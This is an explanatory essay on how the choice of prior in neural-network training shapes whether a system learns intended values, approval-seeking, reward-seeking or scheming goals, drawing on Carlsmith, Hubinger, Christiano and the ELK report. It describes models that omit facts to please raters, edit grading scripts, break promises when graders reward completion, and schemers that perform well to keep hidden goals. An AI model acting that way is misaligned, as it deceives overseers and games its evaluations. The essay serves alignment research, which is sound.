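# How the choice of prior decides whether training yields an approval-seeking, reward-seeking or intended-value goal

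## Three goals that fit the same training data

A developer trains a neural network by showing it examples, scoring its outputs, and slightly adjusting its weights (the numbers, often billions of them, that determine how it turns an input into an output) in whatever direction raises the score. The standard procedure is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD. After enough steps the network does well on the examples, but this doesn't determine how it will behave on other inputs, because many different input-output rules agree on any finite set of examples and disagree elsewhere.

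*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes two well-known cases in which a system's behavior looked correct throughout training. A game-playing agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. A network that seemed to detect pneumonia in X-rays had learned to recognize which hospital took the picture.

A system capable enough to pursue goals may pursue what its designers intended, the approval of the people who score it, or the score itself. If all three goals would have scored equally well in training, the training data cannot determine which one the system ends up with. The result then depends on the prior, which is the probability that the training process gives each input-output function before accounting for the training data. Researchers disagree about which prior describes neural network training,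 and the priors they propose favor different goals.

### An assistant that learns from ratings

Suppose a company trains an assistant on human ratings. Raters mark the assistant's answers to requests, and a program turns the marks into a reward, a number that guides changes to the assistant's weights. One request is for a summary of a two-page lease. The assistant writes a clear, accurate summary, and the rater, who has read the lease carefully, gives it top marks.

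An assistant with an intended-value goal pursues what the designers meant the training signal to stand for, so it would write that summary to help the user understand the lease. An assistant with an approval-seeking goal does or says whatever the human raters will judge good, true or not. It would write the same summary, because this rater would catch a mistake. An assistant with a reward-seeking goal maximizes the reward signal within the training episode (the stretch of activity that training scores as a unit), however the program computes that signal. It would also write the accurate summary, because the reward depends on the rater's mark.

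In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) compares such systems to engineers who make widgets. One engineer wants to make good widgets, while another makes them to get good performance reviews. As long as the reviews are accurate, an inspector who looks only at the widgets cannot tell the two engineers apart.

Carlsmith's categories differ slightly from the ones here. He groups the approval-seeker and the reward-seeker together as "reward-on-the-episode seekers", but warns that such models could behave very differently depending on which part of the reward process they care about. His "training saint" pursues whatever the process rewards, including in situations that never came up in training. That goal is the same as the intended-value goal only where the reward matches the designers' intention.

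### A rater who can be fooled and a grader that can be edited

In another case, the lease is ninety pages long, the rater has ten minutes, and a harsh penalty clause is on page 70. The intended-value assistant reports the clause. The approval-seeking assistant has no reason to, since the rater will never know it is missing and may well give a better mark to a shorter, more cheerful summary. The reward-seeking assistant also leaves it out.

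Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a starker version in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. An AI runs a vault that holds a diamond, using machinery too complicated for its owners to follow, so they judge its plans by what the camera will show. Some plans keep the diamond safe, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera and look just as good on the screen. The obvious remedy is to train the AI to answer questions about what is really happening in the room, but training can use only questions that humans can answer reliably, and two kinds of answerer do equally well on those. A direct translator reports what is in its own world model, the part of the network that represents how things are, including people and raters. A human simulator predicts what a person watching the video would say. If the humans who labeled the data made no mistakes, the two have identical training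 loss, and Christiano and his coauthors do not find it obvious which one gradient descent would reach.

An assistant with the intended-value goal behaves differently from the other two when it could fool the rater. Distinguishing approval-seeking from reward-seeking requires a flaw in the grader. Suppose the assistant writes software, and its reward is computed by a test script that it can edit. Rewriting the script so that every test passes raises the reward but doesn't improve anyone's opinion of the code, and would lower that opinion if somebody noticed. The reward-seeking assistant edits the script, and the other two leave it alone.

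Real models have shown roughly this behavior. In one transcript from Højmark and colleagues, a user asks for an odd number while metadata shows that the grader rewards even ones, and the model sets aside the user's request to satisfy the grader. The team, from Apollo Research (which tests AI models for deceptive behavior) and OpenAI, says it picked such transcripts by hand, so they show only that the behavior occurs.

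In their main experiment, the researchers took saved intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a reinforcement learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version further on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to choose between finishing the job and keeping an explicit promise. A version from late in the run broke the promise 87 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9 percent of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an early version the figures were 40 and 24 percent. So by late in the run the model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader rewarded, and its behavior would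 not have revealed this as long as the grader rewarded what the leadership preferred.

The experiment does not distinguish models that value reward for its own sake from models that try to please the grader for some further end, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whenever it conditions its behavior on its beliefs about the grader. The second kind includes a fourth candidate, the schemer, which has some other long-term goal and performs well in training in order to keep that goal. Carlsmith's example is an engineer who would rather compose music but is wired to a machine that adjusts his brain whenever his widgets disappoint, so he makes excellent widgets in the hope of keeping his taste for music. (Carlsmith uses "schemer" a little more widely, for any model that performs well in training to gain power later.) A schemer's long-term goal could be almost anything.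 While it believes that training can still change it, it does whatever scores best, so its behavior in the lease test and the vault test would depend on what its graders reward.

### The odds formula

Bayes' rule puts the dependence on the prior in one line. For two candidate goals A and B:

P(A | data) / P(B | data) = ( P(A) / P(B) ) × ( P(data | A) / P(data | B) )

The left side is the posterior odds, or how much more probable A is than B given the data. The first factor on the right is the prior odds. The second is the likelihood ratio, which compares how well each goal fits, or predicts, the training signal.

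When two goals fit the training data equally well, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the posterior odds equal the prior odds. If approval-seeking was eight times as probable as the intended-value goal before training, it is eight times as probable afterwards. Another million leases that the raters judge correctly would not change these odds, because each contributes a factor of 1. For this reason, Højmark and colleagues expect that simply widening the range of training tasks will not remove reward-seeking, since a competent reward-seeker may score as well as a model with the right aims. Exact ties are worth understanding first because the prior alone then determines which goal is more probable, but they are an idealization, since rating errors can favor a model that predicts the raters' judgments, including their mistakes.

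The formula describes an ideal learner that considers every hypothesis at once. SGD updates a single set of weights step by step and never computes a posterior, so applying the formula to SGD assumes that training behaves, at least roughly, as if it computed one.

### What a prior is spread over

A prior can assign probability to weights, functions or programs. A weight setting is a complete list of the network's numbers, a function pairs every possible input with an output, and a program is a particular method of computing. Different programs can compute the same function, as long multiplication and repeated addition do. *Programs as Singularities* (2025) calls the difference between an algorithm and the function it computes one of the central lessons of logic and computer science for mathematics. Different weight settings can also compute the same function. For example, swapping two neurons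 in a layer along with all their connections changes the list of weights but not the function. The map from weights to functions, called the parameter-function map, is therefore many-to-one. The approval-seeking and intended-value assistants agree on every training example but give different answers on the ninety-page lease, so they compute different functions.

The choice among the three matters because a uniform prior over one is not uniform over the others. A uniform prior over functions is useless for prediction. There are 2²⁰ ways, about a million, to answer twenty unseen yes-or-no questions, and if all are equally probable, good performance in training gives no information about the next answer. Any explanation of why networks generalize therefore needs a prior that favors some functions over others.

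The description length of a function is the number of bits in the shortest program that computes it in a chosen programming language. A prior based on description length gives a function whose shortest program has L bits a weight of 2⁻ᴸ, so each additional bit halves the probability. *Binarized Neural Networks Converge Toward Algorithmic Simplicity* (2025) describes the universal prior, a close relative that adds up 2⁻ᴸ over every program that produces a given output, where L is each program's length. The sum is the chance that a randomly generated program would produce that output. Changing the language can lengthen some programs and shorten others.

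A function's parameter-space volume is the share of all weight settings, weighted by their probability at initialization, that produce it. If you drew weights at random until a draw fit the training data, each function that fits would turn up with probability proportional to its volume. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, discuss the strong claim that training samples functions in this Bayesian way. They think it is probably false for real networks but find weaker versions reasonable. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, compared random sampling with gradient descent in small networks with two-valued weights. With 30 training images of handwritten digits, gradient descent produced a network that read 58.7 percent of new digits correctly, against 28.5 percent for a typical random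 setting that fit the same images. With 600 images, the figures were 88.5 and 75.0 percent. On these small problems, random sampling approximated training poorly when data were scarce and better as data increased.

Researchers describe both of these priors as a preference for simplicity, and the two are easy to confuse. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) distinguishes minimum description length from the learning coefficient, which measures how fast the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks as the required fit gets closer. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), whether this geometric picture also predicts which solutions gradient descent selects remains a central open question.

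A speed prior lowers a function's probability the more computing steps it needs. One common form adds the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps to the description length, so doubling the running time lowers the probability as much as adding one bit to the program. A circuit-depth prior penalizes only steps that must happen one after another. That version suits networks with a fixed number of layers, which can do many computations in parallel but only a limited number in sequence. Carlsmith applies the idea of a speed penalty to schemers, which must use some of their computation to work out that good behavior in training serves their long-term goal.

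### A worked example with invented numbers

The numbers below are made up to show how the three priors can rank the same goals differently.

Suppose all three assistants share one world model, and we count only the bits that each goal needs on top of it. The shared part is very large, but it doesn't affect the odds, which depend only on the differences between candidates. For a sense of scale, Scherlis and Belrose estimate that the chance of randomly drawing a model that behaves almost identically to the small language model Pythia 31M is 1 in 10^360,000,000, or about 1.2 billion bits. Suppose also that the reward-seeking goal needs 20 additional bits, the approval-seeking goal 25 and the intended-value goal 30. The percentages in the table treat these three goals as the only possibilities.

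| Invented quantity | Reward-seeking | Approval-seeking | Intended-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest program, in bits | 20 | 25 | 30 |
| Probability by description length | 97% | 3% | 0.1% |
| Base-2 logarithm of computing steps | 18 | 14 | 6 |
| Length plus logarithm of steps | 38 | 39 | 36 |
| Probability by length and speed | 18% | 9% | 73% |
| Weight settings, out of 2¹⁰⁰ | 2⁸⁰ | about 2⁸⁶ | 2⁷⁰ |
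| Probability by volume | 1.5% | 98.5% | under 0.01% |

Reward-seeking is the most probable of the three goals under a description-length prior. It is 5 bits shorter than approval-seeking, which makes it 2⁵, or 32, times as probable, and 10 bits shorter than the intended-value goal, which makes it 1,024 times as probable.

Now suppose the prior also penalizes running time. The reward-seeking program takes 2¹⁸ steps, about 262,000, because it has to work out how the grader arrives at its number. The approval-seeking program takes 2¹⁴ steps to simulate a rater, and the intended-value program takes only 64, because it looks up the answer in the world model and reports it. The totals become 38, 39 and 36 respectively, so the intended-value goal is now 4 times as probable as reward-seeking and 8 times as probable as approval-seeking.

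To compare the goals by volume, suppose the network has 100 bits of weights. A program of length L fixes L of them and leaves 100−L free, so it occupies 2¹⁰⁰⁻ᴸ settings. The 20-bit reward-seeking program therefore occupies 2⁸⁰ settings, the 30-bit intended-value program 2⁷⁰, and the 25-bit approval-seeking program 2⁷⁵. But suppose the network can also predict a rater's verdict in 2¹² other, non-overlapping ways, each 26 bits long. Each occupies 2⁷⁴ settings, for a total of 2⁸⁶. Approval-seeking then occupies about 64 times as many settings as reward-seeking and about 65,000 times as many as the intended-value goal.

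Modest changes to the inputs would undo these results. If the reward-seeking program needed 2¹⁶ steps instead of 2¹⁸, it would tie with the intended-value goal on length and speed. If approval-seeking had about 64 implementations instead of 4,096, it would tie with reward-seeking on volume.

Even the contrast between the first prior and the third depends on whether a prior counts only the shortest program for each goal, as the description-length figures do, or all of them. The universal prior adds up all of them, so the 4,096 longer approval-seeking programs raise that goal's weight from 2⁻²⁵ to roughly 2⁻¹⁴. That is well above the 2⁻²⁰ for reward-seeking and agrees with the volume count. The algorithmic coding theorem implies that, for finite outputs in a universal language, the two ways of counting agree up to a constant that is the same for every output. But the constant varies with the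 language, and here a constant of 11 bits is enough to move approval-seeking from second place to first.

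## Honest answers and predicted human answers under description length

The bit counts in the example above are invented. In 2021, Paul Christiano and Evan Hubinger tried to work out how the counts would compare for a model that answers questions. There, the human simulator is the approval-seeking candidate and the direct translator is the intended-value candidate.

### Two models that differ in their last step

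In Christiano's example, a model receives several days of video and answers questions about what will happen next, such as whether Alice will take the train home tonight. People watch the later footage and write down the answers, which the developer uses to train the model. Suppose the trained model predicts internally that somebody will blackmail Alice tomorrow, in a way that people watching the footage would miss. A direct translator would mention the blackmail if a user asked. A human simulator would answer that nothing is wrong, because the people who wrote the training answers would have said so.

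Christiano (2021), in *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, gives two reasons why training might produce the human simulator. The training answers may contain predictable mistakes, which the simulator reproduces and the translator does not, so the simulator fits the data better. Also, a model that already has to predict people can reuse that machinery to answer questions, whereas it may have to build new machinery to put its own conclusions into words. This reuse affects the simulator's probability under the prior, so it can favor the simulator even if every training answer is right.

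Hubinger (2021), in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, turned the argument about machinery into a comparison of two models:

M₊(x, q) = f₊(q, D(W(x)))

M₋(x, q) = f₋(q, D(W(x)))

Here x is the input, such as a video, and q is a question about it. The world model W turns the input into a set of basic statements about the situation, and the deduction step D draws conclusions from them. Both models use W and D and differ only in the last function. The honest function, f₊, finds the conclusion that answers the question and translates it into English. The mimic, f₋, searches the conclusions for one of the form "the person answers a to question q about x" and outputs a.

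Hubinger assumes that both models fit the training data perfectly, which he admits is questionable if training stops early. Their posterior odds then equal their prior odds. Under a description-length prior, the probability of each model is roughly P(W) × P(D) × P(f | W), and the first two factors cancel because the models share them. Write C(f | W) for −log₂ P(f | W), the number of bits needed to specify f once W is available. The honest model is at least as probable as the mimic only if

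C(f₊ | W) ≤ C(f₋ | W)

Without a world model to draw on, f₊ would be much longer, because it would have to contain a complete mapping from the model's internal statements to English. The mimic doesn't have to interpret the question or the answer, since it treats the question as a string of characters to put to a simulated person. The condition therefore depends on how much of the mapping W already contains.

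### Language inside the world model

Hubinger finds it very plausible that W contains enough information. A world model that can predict people must include a great deal about how they use language, and f₊ could reuse that information, so its description might be no longer than that of f₋. That would only make the two equally short, so something else would still have to favor the honest function.

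He also describes two kinds of world model for which the condition fails. In the first, W predicts what people say by simulating their neurons. The simulation produces English sentences but contains no simple rule connecting the word "blackmail" to the model's own statements about blackmail, so f₊ has to specify that connection itself. In the second, W includes a higher-level procedure that maps what people observe to what they say, including their errors. The shortest way to build f₊ may then be to copy the whole procedure. If the people who label the videos conclude that all is well whenever Alice looks cheerful, the copied procedure gives the same answer, and the supposedly honest function behaves just like the mimic.

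The neuron-level case seems remote for a network that learns mostly from human writing, because predicting words by modeling them directly takes a much shorter description. Copied errors are harder to dismiss, because any accurate model of people has to include their errors, and a description-length prior doesn't distinguish an error from a rule of the language.

The comparison also assumes that each question has one honest answer. A commenter on Hubinger's post objected that answering an open question mostly means choosing which true things to mention, and that choosing well would require something close to a prediction of what people want to hear. This would make f₊ longer and less distinct from f₋. Christiano replied that a developer could handle those choices separately, for example by having models debate which answer is better, as long as f₊ answers the closed factual questions that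 come up in the debate.

### Making the honest function pay for itself

Christiano proposed changing the training process to remove the honest function's disadvantage. An honest model describes language twice, once in its model of people and once in f₊. If the process specified f₊ first, it could use f₊ to narrow down the possible models of people. Specifying the model of people would then take fewer bits, which would make up for the bits spent on f₊.

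The procedure first draws f₊ and f₋ from a simplicity prior, along with the parts of the world model that don't concern how people answer questions. It then draws the rest, including the model of people, and redraws that part until f₊ and f₋ agree on every question in a trusted dataset. Nearly all random models of people would give gibberish answers, so requiring agreement rules out nearly all of them. If a fraction 2⁻ᵏ passes, the condition saves k bits.

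Christiano illustrates this with made-up figures. The world model takes N bits, where N is a trillion, while the honest function takes 10,000 and the mimic 1,000. Under an ordinary simplicity prior, the honest model takes N + 10,000 bits and the mimic N + 1,000, so the prior favors the mimic by 9,000 bits. The two-stage procedure starts out worse, at N + 11,000 bits, because it specifies both functions. But if a random model of people is as likely to use language correctly as a random honest function, only about one in 2^10,000 passes the agreement check. This saves 10,000 bits and brings the total down to N + 1,000, the same as for the mimic.

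This saving is hard to get with an ordinary simplicity prior. A short program could store the agreement condition and search for a model of people that satisfies it, but it would have to repeat this very hard search every time it answered a question. Christiano's procedure does the search during training instead.

Write V for the world model without the people and H for the model of people. Up to some approximations, Hubinger's version of the argument requires that

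C(f₊ | V) ≤ C(H | V) − C(H | V, agreement)

The right side is the saving from the agreement condition. Christiano did not think it could exceed the cost of f₊, so the best outcome is again a tie. To break the tie in favor of honest answers, he would add questions that ordinary labelers get wrong and a more careful process gets right. He also notes that the argument fails if random models of people use language correctly more often than random honest functions do, because the saving is then smaller than the cost.

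### Two attacks on the proposal

Hubinger presents his analysis as a game. A defender proposes a prior under which the honest model should do at least as well as the mimic, and an attacker looks for a dishonest model that does better. The attacker's main advantage is that the second stage accepts any condition. A model's description length includes the bits that state the condition but not the bits that the condition implies.

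In the attack that Hubinger calls composition, the rival model uses f₋ and leaves the entire world model to the second stage. It requires the world model to be logically consistent under the deduction step, rather than requiring f₊ and f₋ to agree. If most random world models are inconsistent, this short test saves many bits. The rival's description length is then C(f₋) + C(test) + C(W | consistent), which could be far less than the C(f₋) + C(W) that the honest model was supposed to match.

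The defender can copy the trick by leaving the whole world model to the second stage and requiring both consistency and agreement, but the two conditions may save some of the same bits. Suppose, continuing with Christiano's figures, that consistency alone determines 4,000 of the 10,000 bits of language. Agreement then saves only another 6,000. The honest function still takes the full 10,000, because the first stage specifies it before the consistency condition applies. The honest model is therefore about 4,000 bits longer than the rival. Hubinger suggests adding more rounds to impose consistency before specifying f₊, but he doesn't know whether this would fully solve the problem.

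A related attack works because the procedure checks conditions on the training data. The rival requires its world model to predict one part of each training input from another. This condition may determine most of the world model, including its language, in which case agreement would save almost no description length. Hubinger therefore revised the proposal to check agreement on all possible inputs. But the two functions should disagree wherever people would be mistaken, so the revised condition requires agreement only on questions that the simulated person can understand and answer correctly.

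This exception allows an attack that Hubinger calls "rocks for brains". A simulated person who understands nothing passes the check automatically, because no question falls within their understanding and the two functions never have to agree. Such a person also has a very short description. If that description takes 500 bits, at least one in 2^500 random models of people passes, so the condition can shorten the honest model by at most 500 bits. In Christiano's example, the honest model would then need at least N + 10,500 bits, compared with N + 1,000 for the mimic.

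The trained model could not use the blank person to represent people, because it would then fail to predict the answers in the training data. The blank person is a problem because it makes the condition easy to satisfy. Hubinger also describes a version that does fit the data, with a detailed model of people for questions about people and a blank one for everything else.

He considers the blank-person problem "basically fatal" to the revised proposal, as the problem with training data was to the original. One possible repair is to drop the reference to the simulated person and require agreement on some simply defined set of basic facts, which he thinks may not be hard to specify. Both problems affect Christiano's remedy but not Hubinger's original condition, which still holds if the world model contains language in a form that f₊ can reuse without copying people's errors.

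### A reporter that must describe people from scratch

Later in 2021, Christiano and colleagues considered penalizing complexity and at first expected the opposite, that the penalty would favor the direct translator. In their vault example, a network called the predictor forecasts what the camera will show. A second part, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions.

To make the comparison concrete, they suppose that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a network of variables in which arrows show which variables depend on which. The human's net might have a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "inside a robber's pack". The predictor's net might have a variable for what occupies each point in space. The direct translator computes the human's variables from the predictor's. In this case, it finds the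 point that contains the diamond and checks which of the human's options that point falls under. The human simulator takes only the video and the vault's actions from the predictor and infers what a human would conclude from them.

The simulator therefore has to specify every human concept and all the relationships among them. The translator has to specify only how each concept appears in the predictor, much like a dictionary. Training a separate reporter for a single kind of question, such as where diamonds are, could increase the translator's advantage, because the translator would need only a few dictionary entries while the simulator would still need the rest of the human's net to answer well.

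The counterexample is a very large predictor. As the predictor grows, the translator can keep getting longer, while the simulator stays the same length because it depends only on the human's net. If the predictor represents the world as fields, the translator may have to get from fields to atoms, from atoms to molecules and from molecules to solid bodies before it can say how many people are in the room. Beyond some predictor size, the translator is longer than the whole model of a human.

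Christiano and colleagues work this out for a world that runs on Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to the number of live neighbors. The predictor tracks individual cells. Humans see only the total number of live cells in each block of 1,000 by 1,000, and they think in terms of a few kinds of object that move, flicker or decay. The translator has to store the pattern of cells that makes up each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells in the pattern. The simulator has to store only the rules for how the objects behave, which grow more slowly, so it becomes shorter than the translator when the objects are large enough. This calculation assumes that the patterns have no short description, since the translator could store a highly regular pattern in far fewer bits than the pattern has cells.

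The counterexample shows that a complexity penalty can fail, not that it usually will. Christiano and his coauthors want a training method that works however the predictor turns out, so they reject a method if they find one plausible case in which it produces the simulator. Christiano put the chance that a method meeting this standard exists at perhaps 50 percent.

### What the prior has already paid for

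Hubinger and the vault report differ on the starting point because they count different things as already specified. In Hubinger's setup, the world model includes people and both candidates need the whole world model, so the model of people adds nothing extra to the mimic's description length. In the vault report, the simulator has to build its own model of a human, and every bit of that model counts toward the penalty.

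The table below shows the difference with invented numbers. Christiano's illustrative figures are 1,000 bits for looking up a human's answer and 10,000 for a dictionary. The other figures are based on the assumption that a model of a human takes 50,000 bits and a very large predictor needs a dictionary of 200,000.

| Situation | Human simulator | Direct translator | Shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporter can reuse the predictor's model of people, but not its language | 1,000 | 10,000 | Simulator |
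| Reporter can reuse both the model of people and its language | 1,000 | about 1,000 | Tie |
| Reporter starts from scratch, small predictor | 50,000 | 10,000 | Translator |
| Reporter starts from scratch, very large predictor | 50,000 | 200,000 | Simulator |

Of these situations, reuse looks closer to real systems. Christiano and colleagues say that in practice the predictor will need a good model of human behavior, and that a reporter trained jointly with it will almost inevitably reuse that model. They set this possibility aside because a method that merely prevented reuse would leave the reporter free to model people on its own, and they wanted a method that also works when there is nothing to reuse. A language model trained on a vast amount of human writing already has a model of people, and whether a description-length prior favors honesty depends mainly on whether the reporter can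 reuse that model's language without also reusing its errors.

Christiano (2021) argued in *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* that the simulator can also have the shorter description when there is nothing to reuse. Suppose people think in terms of solid objects and trees, while the AI thinks in terms of small parts and a different classification of plants. To answer honestly, the AI needs a mapping c from its own states of the world to the human ones. A simulator can avoid c by using its own world model to generate a video and then working out which human-style state of the world would best explain the video. It needs the human world model for this, so the comparison is between the lengths of that model and c.

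Christiano doubts that his earlier proposal would help here. The honest model would still have to specify c, while the simulator would have to specify the human world model. The AI's own model would shorten the simulator's description, because both models describe the same world. People may also have arrived at their world model by searching for simple theories that predict well, in which case it already has a short description under a simplicity prior. There is no similar reason to expect c to be short. Christiano calls this argument shaky and allows that c may be simple.

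### Penalizing reporters that work with many predictors

The length of the reporter alone does not reliably favor the translator, so Christiano and colleagues look for other differences between the translator and a reporter that predicts human answers, including computing time and reliance on the predictor's last steps. One of their ideas still measures length in bits but uses the reporter to help describe the predictor.

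A direct translator works only with a particular predictor. It might decide whether the diamond is in the room by checking whether the predictor's 38th and 187th variables are equal, but those variables would mean something else in a different predictor. A human simulator reads only the predicted video, so it works with any predictor that represents video in the same way. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a penalty that grows with the logarithm of the number of predictors for which a reporter gives plausible answers.

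The penalty has a natural interpretation in terms of description length. Given a model of how humans think, a dictionary between human concepts and the predictor's variables also says a lot about the predictor. The total cost of a reporter R and a predictor is then

C(R) + C(predictor | R works with it)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the predictor takes a million bits, the translator 10,000 and the simulator 2,000. The simulator helps very little in specifying the predictor, so together they take about 1,002,000 bits. If every bit of the translator also helps to specify the predictor, those two take only 1,000,000 bits together, 2,000 fewer than with the simulator. To estimate this saving in practice, Christiano and colleagues would use gradient descent to search for the simplest alternative predictor that works with the reporter, then count the real predictor's complexity only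 beyond that of the alternative.

A dishonest reporter could try to cheat the penalty by memorizing the predictor. Before each answer, it would check a few of the predictor's features, give nonsense if they differed from its memory, and otherwise answer as a human simulator would. This reporter works with exactly one predictor, so it gets the best possible score on the penalty. In the example above, cheating would gain nothing, because the reporter would have to store the million bits itself.

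A simple predictor takes very few bits to memorize. A model of low-level physics could have an enormous number of variables and still have a short description, because the same few laws govern every atom. Suppose this description takes 1,000 bits. A simulator that memorizes it takes about 3,000 bits in total, while the translator takes 10,000 bits and can save at most the 1,000 bits that describe the predictor.

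Christiano and colleagues raise a possible objection to this counterexample. Besides encoding the laws of physics, a predictor of the real world must assign high probability to the arrangements of atoms that make up people, which take a great many bits to describe. Memorizing the predictor would therefore take many bits, and the translator would have more to save. They reply that the simulator can compress the description of people as well as the translator can, since both specify how people answer questions. The translator would then have to make up for its extra length elsewhere. They do not consider the matter settled.

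The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a penalty that doesn't depend on length. A simulator gives the same answer in two worlds that look the same on camera, while a translator may give different ones, so training could reward reporters whose answers vary more. But answers can also vary for reasons unrelated to honesty, so the reward would have to distinguish informative variation from noise.

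Christiano and colleagues see more promise in combining the many-predictors penalty with a general form of Christiano's two-stage proposal. The reporter would store only that a diamond is some configuration of quarks, rather than a full definition of "diamond" in terms of quarks. Training would then search for a configuration that fits what people already believe about diamonds, such as that they are hard and sparkly and come from the earth's mantle. A few such facts might identify diamonds uniquely, which would make the translator much shorter than a complete dictionary. But the search would need a family of definitions that excludes the human simulator, because the simulator's idea of a diamond also fits what people believe. It is not clear that any such family has a short description.

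## The cost of pointing a goal at reward, approval or human values

The human simulator and the direct translator are two ways of answering questions. A system that makes plans also needs a goal, and a description-length prior can compare goals in the same way. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) makes this comparison for a schemer and two kinds of model that do what their designers intend. It mentions approval-seeking and reward-seeking models only as near misses, but the same method applies to them.

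### World model, optimizer and goal

Hubinger treats a model as three parts: a world model W, an optimizer O that works out how to achieve a given goal, and the goal G itself. He doesn't expect real networks to divide so neatly, but the division allows a simple sum:

C(model) = C(W) + C(O) + C(G)

As before, C is a number of bits. He assumes that training is varied and demanding enough that a model can't do well without understanding exactly what its designers want. All the candidates then need the same world model and roughly the same optimizer, so those terms cancel and only the number of bits the goal takes affects the odds.

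Three kinds of model would behave perfectly throughout such training. Hubinger explains them with an analogy he credits to the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which God looks for people who follow the Bible. Jesus follows it because he has the same values as God. Martin Luther wants to do whatever the Bible says, and studies it to find out. Blaise Pascal would rather do mathematics but follows it to stay out of hell. A model like Jesus has the whole training objective written into its goal, which Hubinger calls internal alignment. A model like Luther has a pointer, which is whatever makes a concept already in its world model serve as the goal. Hubinger calls this corrigible alignment. A model like Pascal is a schemer.

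Hubinger ranks the three kinds of model by comparing the shortest model of each kind. A model that has internalized the training objective has to contain all of it, so its goal gets longer as the objective gets more complicated. A model with a pointer only has to contain the simplest description that picks out the right thing in every situation. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as collecting stamps or paperclips, so its shortest possible goal stays the same length however complicated the training objective is. Hubinger concludes that for a complicated enough objective the schemer is the shortest, followed by the model with a pointer and then the model with an internalized goal.

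Hubinger argues that a correct pointer is hard to specify, even though a pointer seems simple. A duckling that treats the first thing it sees as its mother has a very short pointer, but this pointer fails if a person is raising the duckling. An assistant's pointer could likewise pick out whatever a certain computer records, whatever the person in a certain chair says, or whatever the head of the company says. Each of these matches the designers' intention most of the time. If training includes cases where they don't match, only a more exact pointer scores perfectly. A schemer doesn't need that more exact pointer because it adopts whatever behavior it finds that training rewards.

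### Whether the schemer avoids the specification

A commenter on the published talk objected that a schemer needs the same full specification of the training objective as any other model. To perform well, it has to know the objective, and its optimizer has to refer to that objective when it plans. If only the schemer's world model contains the specification, its world model is longer than the others and the C(W) terms don't cancel. If every world model contains it, an aligned model's goal can use the same reference that the schemer uses in planning.

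Suppose the specification takes 10,000 bits and referring to something in the world model takes about 20. By Hubinger's count, the internalized goal takes 10,000 bits and the schemer's goal takes about 20. By the commenter's count, both take about 20, because the 10,000 bits are part of what the models share.

One possible reply relies on Hubinger's distinction between a network's weights and its activations, the temporary values it computes while running. Description length counts only what the weights contain, and a schemer need not store the training objective if it can infer the objective from general knowledge each time it runs. If the world model were as compact as a set of physical laws, its weights might contain no concept of the training objective for an aligned goal to refer to, and the schemer would regain its advantage over a model with an internalized goal. But a model with a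 pointer can also store "do what these people want" and work out what they want while running, as long as it stores enough to identify the people and the relevant sense of wanting.

Networks that learn from human writing seem to store ready-made concepts of honesty, helpfulness and reward. For these networks the objection looks right, and the relevant comparison is between the shortest correct pointer and the shortest long-term goal.

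In *Simplicity arguments*, part of his report on scheming, Carlsmith also questions whether the candidates share an optimizer. If a network needs extra parameters for a schemer's reasoning about reward and about when to stop cooperating, the schemer needs a longer description as well as more computing time, but Hubinger counts only the time.

### Three meanings of "simple"

So far, the comparison has taken "simple" to mean "short when written as a program". Carlsmith calls this re-writing simplicity. To measure it, you would work out what algorithm the network implements, write it in a language such as Python, and measure the length of the code. This assumes that the network implements an algorithm more abstract than its list of weights, since otherwise the program would just reproduce the network.

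Carlsmith's second notion, parameter simplicity, is the number of parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm. He mostly uses this one because it doesn't require translating the network into code and because parameters are a resource that training actually has to allocate. He doesn't say exactly how to measure it.

People also call a hypothesis simple when they just mean it is probable. Suppose one of a thousand people in a town is a murderer, and each is equally likely to be guilty. "The murderer is a man" is about 50% likely, while "the murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" is much less likely. In this sense, the first statement is simpler because it is more probable, so its simplicity can't be evidence for it. Occam's razor, the principle that simpler hypotheses are more probable, is informative only if simplicity means something other than probability.

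The claim that schemers are simple is ambiguous. It could mean that a particular schemer has a short program, or only that a large share of possible models are schemers, so training needs little work to reach one. Carlsmith illustrates the second meaning with a box of gas, where molecules are easier to spread evenly than to pack into one corner because far more arrangements count as evenly spread. This second meaning concerns the size of a set, so it belongs with the counting arguments and gives no information about the length of any one schemer's program.

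Even once the meaning of simplicity is fixed, these lengths matter only if training favors simplicity. Carlsmith finds one explanation for this most convincing: an algorithm that uses fewer parameters leaves more of them free for other work, which raises reward. Another common explanation is that simple patterns are common in the world, so a method that favors simple hypotheses tends to predict well. He points out that this doesn't carry over easily to goals. A simple theory of gravity may be preferable because gravity is simple, but unless some goals are objectively correct, a network has no true goal to discover. For the explanation to cover goals, training would have to extend to them a preference for simplicity that is useful only for facts.

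### The choice of programming language

Changing the language changes the lengths of programs only up to a limit. For any two general-purpose languages U and V there is a constant c such that, for every object x,

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c

where K is the length of the shortest program that produces x. The constant exists because a program in one language can run in the other if a translator precedes it, and c is roughly the length of the longer of the two translators. For a description of millions of bits, a translator of a few hundred makes little difference.

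Comparing two goals involves far fewer bits. If goal A is 50 bits shorter than goal B in language U, changing the language can move each length by up to c, so the difference between them can change by up to 2c. If c is 500 bits, B could be as much as 950 bits shorter than A in language V. The theorem therefore guarantees that the same goal is simpler in both languages only if the gap is larger than 2c.

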